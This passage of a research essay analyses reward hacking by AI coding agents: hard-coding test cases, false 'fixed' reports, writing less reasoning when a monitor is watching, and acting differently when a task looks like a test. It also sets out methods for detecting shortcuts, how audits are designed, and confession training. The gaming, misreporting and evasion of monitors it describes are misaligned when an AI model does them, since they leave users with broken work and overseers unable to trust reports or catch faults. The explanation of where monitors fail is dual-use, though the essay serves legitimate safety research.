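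But a model can learn to mention a cue even when it has no need to. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes training models to acknowledge cues such as the professor's opinion. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that gave high reward to wrong answers marked by cues absent from the earlier training. The paper reports that undetected reward hacks made up 6% of responses afterwards, compared with 88% without the preparatory training. In a third group, which the researchers had first tried to make less biased by cues, the rate was above 88%.

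Whether the models reported the shortcut depended on their earlier training. The shortcut took equally little computation in every group, so its ease allowed the models to stay silent about it but can't have forced them to.

### When there is nobody to tell

The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues for the no-outlet explanation. It describes a model that runs out of legitimate ideas in a training environment with no simulated user. The model could write "I don't know how to do this", but only further attempts at the task can earn reward. After many such environments, the model may learn never to stop, and as it gets smarter, it can use smaller loopholes to keep going.

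Whenever another attempt in the group succeeds, GRPO gives an honest message about being stuck the same negative advantage as a broken patch. Training therefore discourages the honest message rather than merely failing to reward it, even if the successful attempt only special-cased the test.

Some tasks can't be passed honestly. The essay cites an OpenAI audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features the problem description didn't mention. A good engineer would point this out to whoever set the task, but a training environment built this way would give no credit for doing so.

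Developers can add tasks that reward giving up, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. According to the essay, this may only teach the model to report failure early, because it discovers the missing file within a few steps. If no training task turns out to be impossible after ten million tokens of work, the model may learn that reporting failure is never rewarded once it has worked for a long time. Even a model that started out willing to admit failure on long tasks would lose the habit, because training would never reward it.

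Adding long impossible tasks to training might not be enough. A human engineer can give a manager many reasonable replies besides "done" and "I can't", such as "I made one small change you didn't ask for" or "this ticket rests on a misunderstanding". Different companies build the training environments, so the simulated users probably reward different replies. A model with no consistent rule to learn may default to finishing the task no matter what.

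The essay presents these ideas as speculative and offers no direct evidence that simulated users are as careless or inconsistent as the argument requires. Users' reports provide some indirect support. Some say that models lie to them constantly and others say almost never, which is what we would expect if their tasks resemble different training environments. The SWE-Marathon agents that faked results after long attempts also fit the pattern, but the fallback plan explains their behavior just as well.

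The explanation accounts well for an agent that won't say it is stuck, but less well for one that passes the test with a special case and doesn't mention it. In an environment with no reader, a candid report would have earned the same reward as "fixed", so the explanation shows at most that training gave the agent no reason to be candid. An experiment could settle how much this matters. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same long coding tasks, some of them impossible, but give only one copy a simulated user who rewards accurate reports. They would then plant the same loophole in new tasks and count how often each copy uses it and how often it reports doing so.

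### How much written reasoning still reveals

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at finding misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. Overseers may therefore miss much more misbehaviour if models stop writing down what they are doing. The UK government AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

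In May 2026, UK AISI warned that much current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that were likely to weaken. The institute has since tracked those properties in models it tests before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models had managed problems of about six minutes at most.

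This greatly widens the range of shortcuts a model has no need to write about. It also means a model may do some honest work without writing about it, so an overseer who finds nothing in the reasoning learns less about which method the model used. But mathematics is an extreme case. An agent that traces a bug through a project still has to open the files, and the record of its actions will show that it did, even if its reasoning is blank.

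The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. A model needs some of this ability before a penalty on its reasoning can teach it to omit things selectively. But the institute tested models under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often they omit things in ordinary use. Newer models also aren't always better at it. Cheng notes that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability, than all the models current in October 2026.

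OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the two abilities to different causes. Initial training that makes models better at predicting text also makes them better at reasoning without writing, as do some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models get more intelligent.

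One of the architectural changes may already be in use. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". This generally means passing information through the same layers several times before producing the next token, which lets the model compute more without writing more. If so, part of the decline in written reasoning comes from the model's design and would have happened without any penalty on the reasoning.

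Companies report the same trend. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI found a marked decline in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A lack of need to write reasoning down doesn't predict this, because the task requires the same computation whether or not a monitor is watching. The incentive explanation fits better, although a general drop in written reasoning doesn't show that the agents selectively left out incriminating parts.

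UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning as a typical way to stop harm before it happens. But the shortcuts that save the most effort are the least likely to need long reasoning, and research on TRACE, a method of detecting hidden reward hacking, found that monitors more often miss loopholes that take little effort to exploit. A monitor that is good at catching elaborate sabotage plans may therefore still miss the line about 25-kilogram parcels.

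### Silence and intent

Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false. An agent can leave a shortcut out of its report and its reasoning without trying to do that. In the example of eight patches, the training algorithm reinforces silence only because silent patches scored higher, whether or not the model has any view about what its overseer believes. A model can also omit the shortcut without any such view because it had no need to write about the special case, or because it always ends its reports with "fixed".

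The report is false, and the user has equally good reason to reject the patch, whether or not the agent planned to mislead anyone. But the cause matters to a developer who wants to prevent more false reports. A developer who assumes that every unreported shortcut is a deliberate lie might start penalising suspicious reasoning, which would train the model to do what Google's model learned to do by accident.

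Silence about a shortcut would be better evidence of intent if it depended on who was reading. Models can take their readers into account. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. A model that intends to deceive an overseer has to know that the overseer exists, but these remarks don't show that either model left anything out because of that awareness.

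Researchers could test for concealment using contrasting documents like those Højmark and colleagues used to measure reward-seeking. They could train one copy of a model on documents stating that overseers reward admissions and another on documents stating that overseers punish them, then give both copies the same task with the same planted loophole. If both took the shortcut equally often but only the copy that expected punishment didn't report it, neither lack of need nor a fixed habit could explain the difference. That copy would be withholding the information because of what it expected the overseer to do with it, which could fairly be called concealment.

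## What effort and behaviour reveal to an overseer

The shortcut model uses the price of compute, the agent's skill and the audit risk to predict whether the agent will special-case the 25-kilogram parcel. An overseer has to work backwards, inferring from a patch, a token count and perhaps some written reasoning whether the agent took a shortcut and why. Several methods now give useful evidence on whether it did, but finding out why is harder, because agents with quite different faults can submit the same patch.

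### How early the model could have answered

A shortcut takes less work than the task calls for, so low effort is an obvious clue. But the length of the written reasoning is a poor measure of effort, since a model can copy an answer and then write a page of algebra leading up to it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, instead measure how much of its reasoning a model needed before it could earn the reward. Their method, TRACE, has four steps:

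1. Cut the written reasoning at several points, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.
2. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Score these early answers with the checker that supplied the reward. In mathematics, sample five answers and take the share that pass. In coding, generate one program and take the share of tests it passes.
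4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning used, and take the area under the curve.

In symbols, with *x* for the share of the reasoning the model keeps and *R̂* for the proxy reward,

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 E[\hat{R} \mid \text{first } x \text{ of the reasoning}]\,dx$$

Suppose an honest model's early answers pass 0% of the time with none or a quarter of its reasoning, 20% with half, 40% with three quarters, and 100% with all of it. If we plot these pass rates against the fraction of reasoning used and join the points with straight lines, the area under the line is 0.275. A model that copied the answer from the prompt might pass 80% of the time with no reasoning and 100% of the time at every later point, which gives an area of 0.975. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the model's average from before reinforcement learning, when the model had presumably not yet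 learned to exploit anything.

Wang and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to cheat. In mathematics, they either put the right answer at the start of the prompt, disguised as the problem's number, or made the checker accept any negative number. In coding, they either gave the model the correct program and told it not to use that program, or made the checker accept any program containing the word "else". They labelled a response a hack if it passed only because of the loophole. To test this, they gave the model a wrong hint or scored the response with a sound checker.

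TRACE detected hacks better than text monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning. Its F1 score, which reaches 1 when a detector flags every hack and nothing else, was more than 65% higher in mathematics and more than 30% higher in coding. In a more realistic test, the same small model answered problems with and without a loophole. In mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1, against about 0.7 for the text monitor. In coding, it scored only about 0.6, but the text monitor scored below 0.1. The length of the reasoning was uninformative because it changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model was learning to cheat.

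One example shows why reading the reasoning often fails. A horse on a chessboard gets two carrots each time it lands on a black square but loses one for every move, and the disguised hint was 0. The model's working gave 128 − 126 = 2 carrots and found that such a path was possible, but its final answer was 0. A reader could easily take this for a careless slip.

TRACE scores might also help find unknown loopholes. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the answers disguised as problem numbers, but they had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning, so it had little left to discover.

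### What TRACE needs, and what can fool it

TRACE needs the original checker, with its loophole intact, because a corrected one would reject the early cheating answers. It needs a starting model that doesn't already cheat, or the threshold will be too high. It also needs some written reasoning to cut short. One of the small models learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so Wang and colleagues had to leave it out of that comparison.

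TRACE should also become less effective as loopholes take more work. If an agent spends 40 thousand tokens on an honest repair and only then discovers that it can special-case the test, its early answers will fail and its score will look honest. Wang and colleagues tested a text monitor, but not TRACE, on loopholes of increasing difficulty, replacing a plain hint such as 12 with an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn to use the harder hints, and a large monitor caught the models more easily because they had to write out the calculation. Reading the reasoning is therefore most useful for harder loopholes, which TRACE should be more likely to miss.

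False alarms are a bigger worry, because an honest model can answer early when it already knows the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its internal activations partway through its reasoning. On general-knowledge questions with no loophole, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end in 215 of 522 responses. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable only gradually.

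Boppana and colleagues also found that larger models in the same family settled on their answers sooner. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its reasoned one on 67% of questions. So as models improve, more of their honest answers will score like shortcuts on TRACE. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this by measuring how much scores have risen on clean questions.

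### Later tests and rivals

TRACE was useful but less impressive in later tests. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores for TRACE of around 60% in coding and logic, and at most 53% early in mathematics training, when a warning would be most useful. The paper's own method, GRIFT, scored about 80% in coding and logic. It calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make each response's reasoning more likely, compresses the results and sorts the responses into two groups. An expert, in these experiments a strong language model, then inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacks.

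Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested TRACE on three small models and measured F1 scores of 0.66–0.94 in mathematics and 0.60–0.74 in coding. They chose the threshold using labelled examples, which somewhat inflates these scores. Their alternative, ConfLens, also forces early answers, but it measures how strongly the model favours one continuation instead of whether the answer passes, so it needs no checker. It ran about 15 times faster than TRACE, and did about as well in mathematics and better in coding. Asking the models how likely their answers were to pass did not work as a substitute, because they often reported less confidence when they were taking a shortcut.

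An overseer with access to the model's internals can also detect shortcuts without relying on written reasoning. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations a model produces while it writes code. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems and labelled attempted shortcuts separately from successful ones. An agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another has still tried to cheat, but a detector trained only on successful hacks learns to treat it as honest. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, such detectors rated an attempted shortcut as more suspicious than clean work only 13–65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Detectors trained on attempts did so 96–99.8% of the time.

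These near-perfect figures come from one model. Also, 98.2% of the shortcuts on those problems involved changing the tests, which is fairly easy to spot. A line about 25-kilogram parcels hidden in a large project would be harder to spot.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 5% of the answers a checker accepts are shortcuts, and a high TRACE score, or some other flag, catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of honest answers. Out of 1,000 accepted answers, it flags 45 of the 50 shortcuts and 95 of the 950 honest answers. Only 45 of the 140 flagged answers, or 32%, are shortcuts.

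How often this flag is right depends heavily on how common shortcuts are. In Gray Swan's tests, 0.8% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs and 50.9% of Grok 4.7's contained cheating. If the same shares of their accepted answers were shortcuts, about 7% of Astra's flagged answers and 90% of Grok's would be shortcuts.

A 90% catch rate is also optimistic for a model that reads transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested detectors on 517 transcripts covering 54 kinds of hack. GPT-5.2 caught 45% of the hacks when it saw transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. At a 63% catch rate and the same false alarm rate, 25% of flagged answers would be shortcuts.

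A second test can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose the overseer removes or falsifies the loophole, and that this exposes 95% of shortcuts but also fails 5% of honest answers. If the two tests make their errors independently, the odds that an answer failing both is a shortcut are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 9$$

or 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A flagged answer that passes the second test is a shortcut only about 2% of the time.

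A second test helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Running ConfLens after TRACE would add little, because both would probably flag an honest answer to a question the model finds easy. If the second test wrongly failed 60% of the honest answers that the first had flagged, instead of 5%, only about 43% of the answers that failed both would be shortcuts.

Tracing where an answer came from gives a different kind of evidence. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes checking whether each value in an answer came from a command the agent ran, something it read, or text it typed itself. A typed value counts as cheating only if a judge model finds that the task required the agent to compute it. This method should catch a shipping price typed into the code, no matter how early the model's answer was fixed.

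### Taking the loophole away

For the shipping bug, an overseer can remove the loophole simply by running the patch on a 30-kilogram parcel, since only a real repair, not the special case, returns the right price.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did something similar for logic problems. The model sees descriptions of trains, some of them eastbound, and has to find a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". It can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the researchers renamed every train and car and checked the same answer again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. The test also caught a GPT-5 answer that was written like a general rule but named specific cars. The test requires no access to the model's reasoning or internals.

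Rerunning the agent is less reliable than retesting its output, because honest work can fail by bad luck. If an agent's honest repairs succeed 70% of the time, a rerun without the loophole will fail 30% of the time even if the agent never cheated. To get the false alarm rate below 5%, the overseer would have to flag the agent only after three failures in a row.

All these tests require the overseer to know what to change. *Bad Genius* (2026) tries to automate finding it. Whenever the software around a model changes, a second agent looks for changes to the benchmark that would erase the latest improvement without altering what the tasks are meant to measure. If the improvement disappears, it probably depended on a shortcut.

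### Three agents with the same patch

Suppose both tests agree and the overseer is confident that the agent took a shortcut on the hard task. At least three kinds of agent would have done so:

- A *thrifty* agent is the one in the worked example. It could do the repair, but it gives up too much reward for the 40 thousand tokens.
- A *struggling* agent faces the same price of compute, but its honest repairs succeed only 50% of the time, not 70%.
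- An *undeterred* agent is as skilled as the thrifty one but acts as if audits never happened (*q* = 0).

The distinction matters because each kind of agent needs a different remedy. A larger budget might fix the thrifty agent, while the struggling one needs easier work or more training. More audits would not change the undeterred agent's behaviour unless it was first trained to take audits into account.

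Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle questions like this. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which describes what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy,

$$\pi = p(R)$$

Any reward function can explain any policy if it is paired with the right planner. Suppose the coding agent special-cases every test it can. Its reward function might favour passing tests, with a planner that pursues reward competently. Its reward function might be zero everywhere, with a planner that produces these patches whatever the reward. Or its reward function might favour failing tests, with a planner that always chooses the action with the least reward. All three explanations predict the same patches in every situation,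 so watching the agent on more tasks won't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account doesn't rule out the absurd ones either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. Any account must contain enough information to reproduce the agent's behaviour. "It wants nothing and does this" adds almost nothing to that, so it is among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. A sensible account is longer because it must also specify which actions were mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information.

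To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, an overseer has to assume something about the agent beforehand. Resource rationality is one such assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it for people and object that it would require human goals to roughly match what evolution optimises for, which they don't. For a trained model, the parallel assumption is that its goals match its training reward. Overseers are in a better position because they know what the reward was and can change it, but whether the model pursues that reward is often what they are trying to find out.

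### Changing the budget, the task and the loophole

If an overseer assumes that the agent compares net values as in the shortcut model, a few well-chosen changes can distinguish the three agents. The table gives the value of honest work, then the value of the shortcut. On the easy task, honest work takes each agent 10 thousand tokens and succeeds 95% of the time.

| Agent | Hard task, usual price | Hard task, free tokens | Easy task, usual price |
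|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.50 / 0.585: shortcut | 0.70 / 0.605: honest | 0.90 / 0.585: honest |
| Struggling | 0.30 / 0.585: shortcut | 0.50 / 0.605: shortcut | 0.90 / 0.585: honest |
| Undeterred | 0.50 / 0.93: shortcut | 0.70 / 0.95: shortcut | 0.90 / 0.93: shortcut |

Removing the penalty for using tokens makes only the thrifty agent honest. An easy task with the usual penalty makes both the thrifty and the struggling agents honest. The undeterred agent still takes the shortcut on the easy task because it saves 6 thousand tokens and the agent sees no risk. It values the shortcut at 0.93 and honest work at 0.90.

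An overseer can also learn about an agent by changing how much effort the loophole takes. If using it on the easy task took 14 thousand tokens instead of 4 thousand, the undeterred agent would value the shortcut at 0.88 and do the work honestly. An agent that still cheated would not be weighing effort as the model assumes, and might simply have a habit of special-casing tests.

Real agents can combine these faults. If compute were twelve times as expensive, an otherwise thrifty agent would take the shortcut on the easy task too, and only the free-token test would distinguish it from the undeterred agent. An agent may also fail to realise that its method is illegitimate. That was probably not the main problem in *BAITBENCH*, where agents identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59% of the 681 runs judged to be reward hacking. A prompt that drew attention to validity reduced Claude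 Opus 4.6's hacking by only about 6 percentage points.

Removing an agent's reason to save tokens is harder in practice than in the table. Its reluctance to use them is partly a habit from training, so it may keep saving tokens after the overseer lifts the limit. If it still takes the shortcut, the overseer can't immediately conclude that it lacks the skill.

Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes an experiment that assigns token budgets at random, which would help an overseer distinguish a struggling agent from a thrifty one. With the loophole closed, the struggling agent's success rate would level off at about 50% however large the budget, while the thrifty agent's would keep rising to 70%.

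Nobody seems to have run this experiment yet, and as proposed it would measure accuracy, not shortcuts. To learn about shortcuts, researchers would have to repeat it with the loophole open and retest each accepted answer with the loophole removed.

There is already some evidence that a bigger compute budget can lead to more shortcuts. When Helff and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high on the train problems, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84. They suggest that the model may use some of the extra computation to find and exploit loopholes. The shortcut model allows for this if loopholes take effort to find, but in that case more compute makes cheating easier as well as honest work. As expected, shortcuts were more common on harder tasks, with 40 on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest across all the models.

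### When the agent suspects a test

All these comparisons assume that the agent would behave the same way outside the experiment, which may not be true. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models used a loophole almost every time during training, when the prompt described it, and almost never once the researchers removed the description. An overseer who saw only one of these settings would badly misjudge how the models behave in the other.

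Suspecting a test can have a similar effect. In the experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the task was labelled as part of a benchmark. Suppose an agent cheats 34% of the time when it believes it is doing real work and 7% of the time when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of tests, an evaluation will put its cheating rate at about 12%, although the rate in everyday use is 34%.

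An agent that suspects it is being tested can also mislead the overseer. Unlimited tokens, an oddly easy task and a conveniently placed answer file are all signs of an experiment. If an agent undeterred from cheating works honestly because the offer of unlimited tokens looks like a test, the overseer will conclude that it cuts corners only to save tokens and give it a larger budget. Checking whether the agent's reasoning mentions a test helps only partly, because models can leave such thoughts out.

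The overseer can reduce the problem by experimenting on ordinary jobs. It can vary budgets at random within the normal range and rely on users' own weak tests as the loopholes. The overseer applies TRACE and the 30-kilogram parcel to finished work, so they can't alert the agent while it is choosing a method. But an agent that treats every job as a possible test may behave well in all of them. To learn what it would do if it were sure that nobody was checking, the overseer would have to convince it of that while secretly checking, and this gets harder as models get better at recognising tests.

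## Audits, penalties and credit for admitting a shortcut

An overseer can make the line about 25-kilogram parcels not worth writing, even without knowing why an agent writes it. In the shortcut model, the overseer can audit more patches, punish caught shortcuts more heavily, or reward the agent for admitting a shortcut. Economists worked out how these measures interact for human offenders, and part of their reasoning carries over to trained models.

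### Fewer audits, heavier penalties

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as quantities that the public chooses. One can stand in for the other, so a state can employ fewer police if it sets higher fines. In the worked example, an agent that has to commit at the start gives up the shortcut once its expected loss to audits exceeds its gain:

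$$q\,(0.95 + F) > 0.43$$

The penalty *F* has to exceed 0.48 if audits catch 30% of shortcuts, 3.35 if they catch 10%, and about 42 if they catch 1%. Each audit requires a strong check, while raising the penalty only requires changing a number in the training code. The policy that takes the least effort therefore seems to be to audit almost nothing and punish the few caught shortcuts very severely.

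That policy suits an agent that knows the odds and calculates, but a trained model learns from the penalties it actually received. If a training step contains 100 shortcuts and audits catch 1% of them on average, there is a 37% chance that the audits catch none, in which case the step reinforces shortcuts without penalizing any.

The training algorithm also limits what one penalty can achieve. Standard GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which a huge penalty inflates. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no advantage in a group of *K* answers can fall below −(*K* − 1)/√*K*. For 16 answers the limit is −3.75, whether the penalty is 50 or 5 million. As the penalty on one answer grows, the advantage of each of the other 15, including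 any uncaught shortcuts, approaches +0.25. Without the division, Becker's trade-off holds for the average update, which depends only on the chance of an audit multiplied by the drop in reward.

### Announcing audits

A company can also tell a trained model that someone will check its work. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so it could pass only by cheating. The model cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. It cheated on 8 when told in the prompt that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on 6 when told either that a person would review the work or that "This session is recorded."

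But the most effective sentence, "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", mentioned no observer and left only 1 cheat. Ghosh also offered the model a second tool, falsely described as unrecorded. An agent trying to avoid detection should have moved its cheating there, but the model used it for none of the 4 remaining cheats. These notices may work mainly by reminding the model of a norm.

Other models respond less. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) told agents on similar tasks that a human auditor would review every file change. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fell from 97% to 75%, and Kimi K3's from 95% to 43%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time with or without the notice. Across the five models in the preregistered test, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.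 The notice made DeepSeek and Qwen reason about detection more often while cheating, and one Qwen agent reasoned that a human auditor would understand why it had edited the test.

### What a caught shortcut should earn

Audits during training are more dependable, because they change what the model learns. Li and colleagues studied how to use a limited number of them. In their main experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each of 16 programming problems at every step. A weak checker scored every answer, but if an answer defined its own test function, the checker ran that function instead of the real tests. A strong checker ran the real tests, but only on about a third of the answers that had passed the weak check. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, and code that compiled but failed earned 0.5. At the start, about 24% of the model's answers already exploited the loophole.

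The obvious reward for a caught hack is 0.5, the same as for any other failure. The table shows the advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, for a group with 4 hacks and 12 honest failures where audits catch all 4 hacks.

| Reward for each hack | Group mean | Advantage of hacks | Advantage of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (ordinary failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
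| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

With the ordinary failure reward, all 16 answers score the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. The caught hacks lose their reinforcement, but training does not discourage them, and hacks in unaudited groups still gain. The *reflected penalty* places a caught hack as far below the failure reward *b* as a pass, which earns *a*, is above it:

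$$2b - a = 2 \times 0.5 - 3.5 = -2.5$$

Every advantage in the group then changes sign, and training pushes against the hacks as hard as it would have pushed towards them.

### Which answers to audit

Li and colleagues recommend starting with the groups in which the fewest answers passed. If *k* of *K* answers pass and the rest earn *b*, each pass has an advantage, after the division, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

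In a group of 16, the push is 3.75 for a lone pass but only 0.56 for each of 12 passes. One strong check that catches a lone hack therefore reverses a much larger push than a check that catches one hack in a group of 12, where each hack needs its own check. Low pass counts also suggest hard problems, where the shortcut model predicts more cheating. In the first five steps, 55–63% of strong checks on groups with few passes caught a hack, compared with 44–46% when Li and colleagues took the groups in random order.

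| Answers audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| About a third, in single answers chosen at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| About a third, in whole groups in random order | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| About a third, in whole groups with the fewest passes first | −2.5 | near zero |
| All that passed | 0.5 | 1–21% |

When audits started with low-pass groups, hacking fell close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. This order also used about half as many strong checks as random order, because the budget was a share of passing answers, which became rarer as hacking declined. As the last row shows, even checking every passing answer did not reliably end hacking when a caught hack earned the ordinary failure reward.

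Although there were fewer hacks, the share of correct answers late in training was about the same as with random audits, so failures must have replaced most of the hacks. But in a second environment, Countdown-Code, the model trained with low-pass audits solved 5.3 percentage points more new problems than one trained with random audits.

The experiments also tested Becker's trade-off, in which a larger penalty makes up for fewer audits. With the reflected penalty, auditing 10% of passing answers failed in both runs and auditing 20% worked in both. Li and colleagues then kept auditing at 10% but lowered the reward for a caught hack to −11.5, which is 15 below a pass instead of 6. By Becker's arithmetic, the larger penalty should have more than made up for auditing half as often. Hacking fell to 2% about halfway through the run, but was back at 10% by the end and reached 45% within ten steps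 after training was continued.

Two methods audit answers at random and scale up the corrections to represent the unaudited answers. In Countdown-Code, both suppressed hacking, but the resulting models solved 6–12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with low-pass auditing. On average, the two methods make the same updates as a full audit, which came within about two points of low-pass auditing. The larger gap therefore seems to come from the randomness of their updates.

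These models were small and each run lasted only 40 steps, so hacking might return in longer training. The strong checker was also reliable and needed fairly few resources. Low-pass auditing needs many attempts at the same task, which a developer has during training but an overseer usually lacks afterwards. An overseer of a deployed agent would have to choose what to audit in another way, such as by looking for high TRACE scores.

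### What an admission should be worth

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added self-reporting to the economics of deterrence. An offender who reports the offence accepts a guaranteed sanction instead of risking a larger one. The authority saves the effort of detecting that offender, and the offender bears less risk. If the guaranteed sanction roughly equals the larger one multiplied by the chance of being caught, reporting becomes worthwhile without making the offence more attractive.

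Once the special case is in the code, staying silent is worth 0.605 to the agent at an audit risk of 30%, so an overseer who wants an admission has to offer a reward above that. But the shortcut uses only 0.02 worth of compute. With that reward, an agent that cheats and confesses would net more than 0.585, compared with 0.50 for honest work, so the overseer would get candid reports but fewer repairs.

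To keep honest work ahead, the credit has to stay below 0.52. At an audit risk of 60%, silence is worth only

$$0.4 \times 0.95 - 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

so any credit between 0.26 and 0.52 draws out admissions without displacing honest work.

This window opens at an audit risk of about 37%, which is also where audits alone deter the agent. Credit therefore can't replace audits for an agent that commits at the start. It is more useful for an agent that tries the repair first and turns to the shortcut only if the repair fails, since deterring that agent takes an audit risk of 81%. Such an agent can also receive a larger credit *d* before it stops trying. Trying first and confessing later beats cheating and confessing at once when

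$$0.50 + 0.30\,(d - 0.02) > d - 0.02$$

which holds for any credit below about 0.73.

| Audit risk | Value of silence | Suitable credit if the agent commits at the start | Suitable credit if it can try the repair first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.605 | none | 0.605–0.73 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.26–0.52 | 0.26–0.73 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.03–0.52 | 0.03–0.73 |

An overseer rarely knows these values, and they vary from task to task. A credit that is safe on the easy task, where honest work nets 0.90, may be too high on a harder one.

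### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a design that doesn't depend on finding this window. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the answer's reward.

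*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding confessions to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained. An agent that followed its instructions can also earn the reward by accurately reporting that it did, so the reward neither favours nor discourages cheating. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose bad behaviour rather than prevent it.

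In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations it didn't confess would be higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in half the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

In one experiment, a judge that was bad at counting words scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

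Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the difficulty of the two tasks. If an honest program has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the model does better by hacking. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead point to the hack, which is the better option if it convinces the judge more than half the time. The argument is strongest for violations that are easy to verify once someone points them out. A claim that nothing is wrong can be as hard to check as the original work, so a model that could predict what the judge would miss might do just as well by denying the violation.

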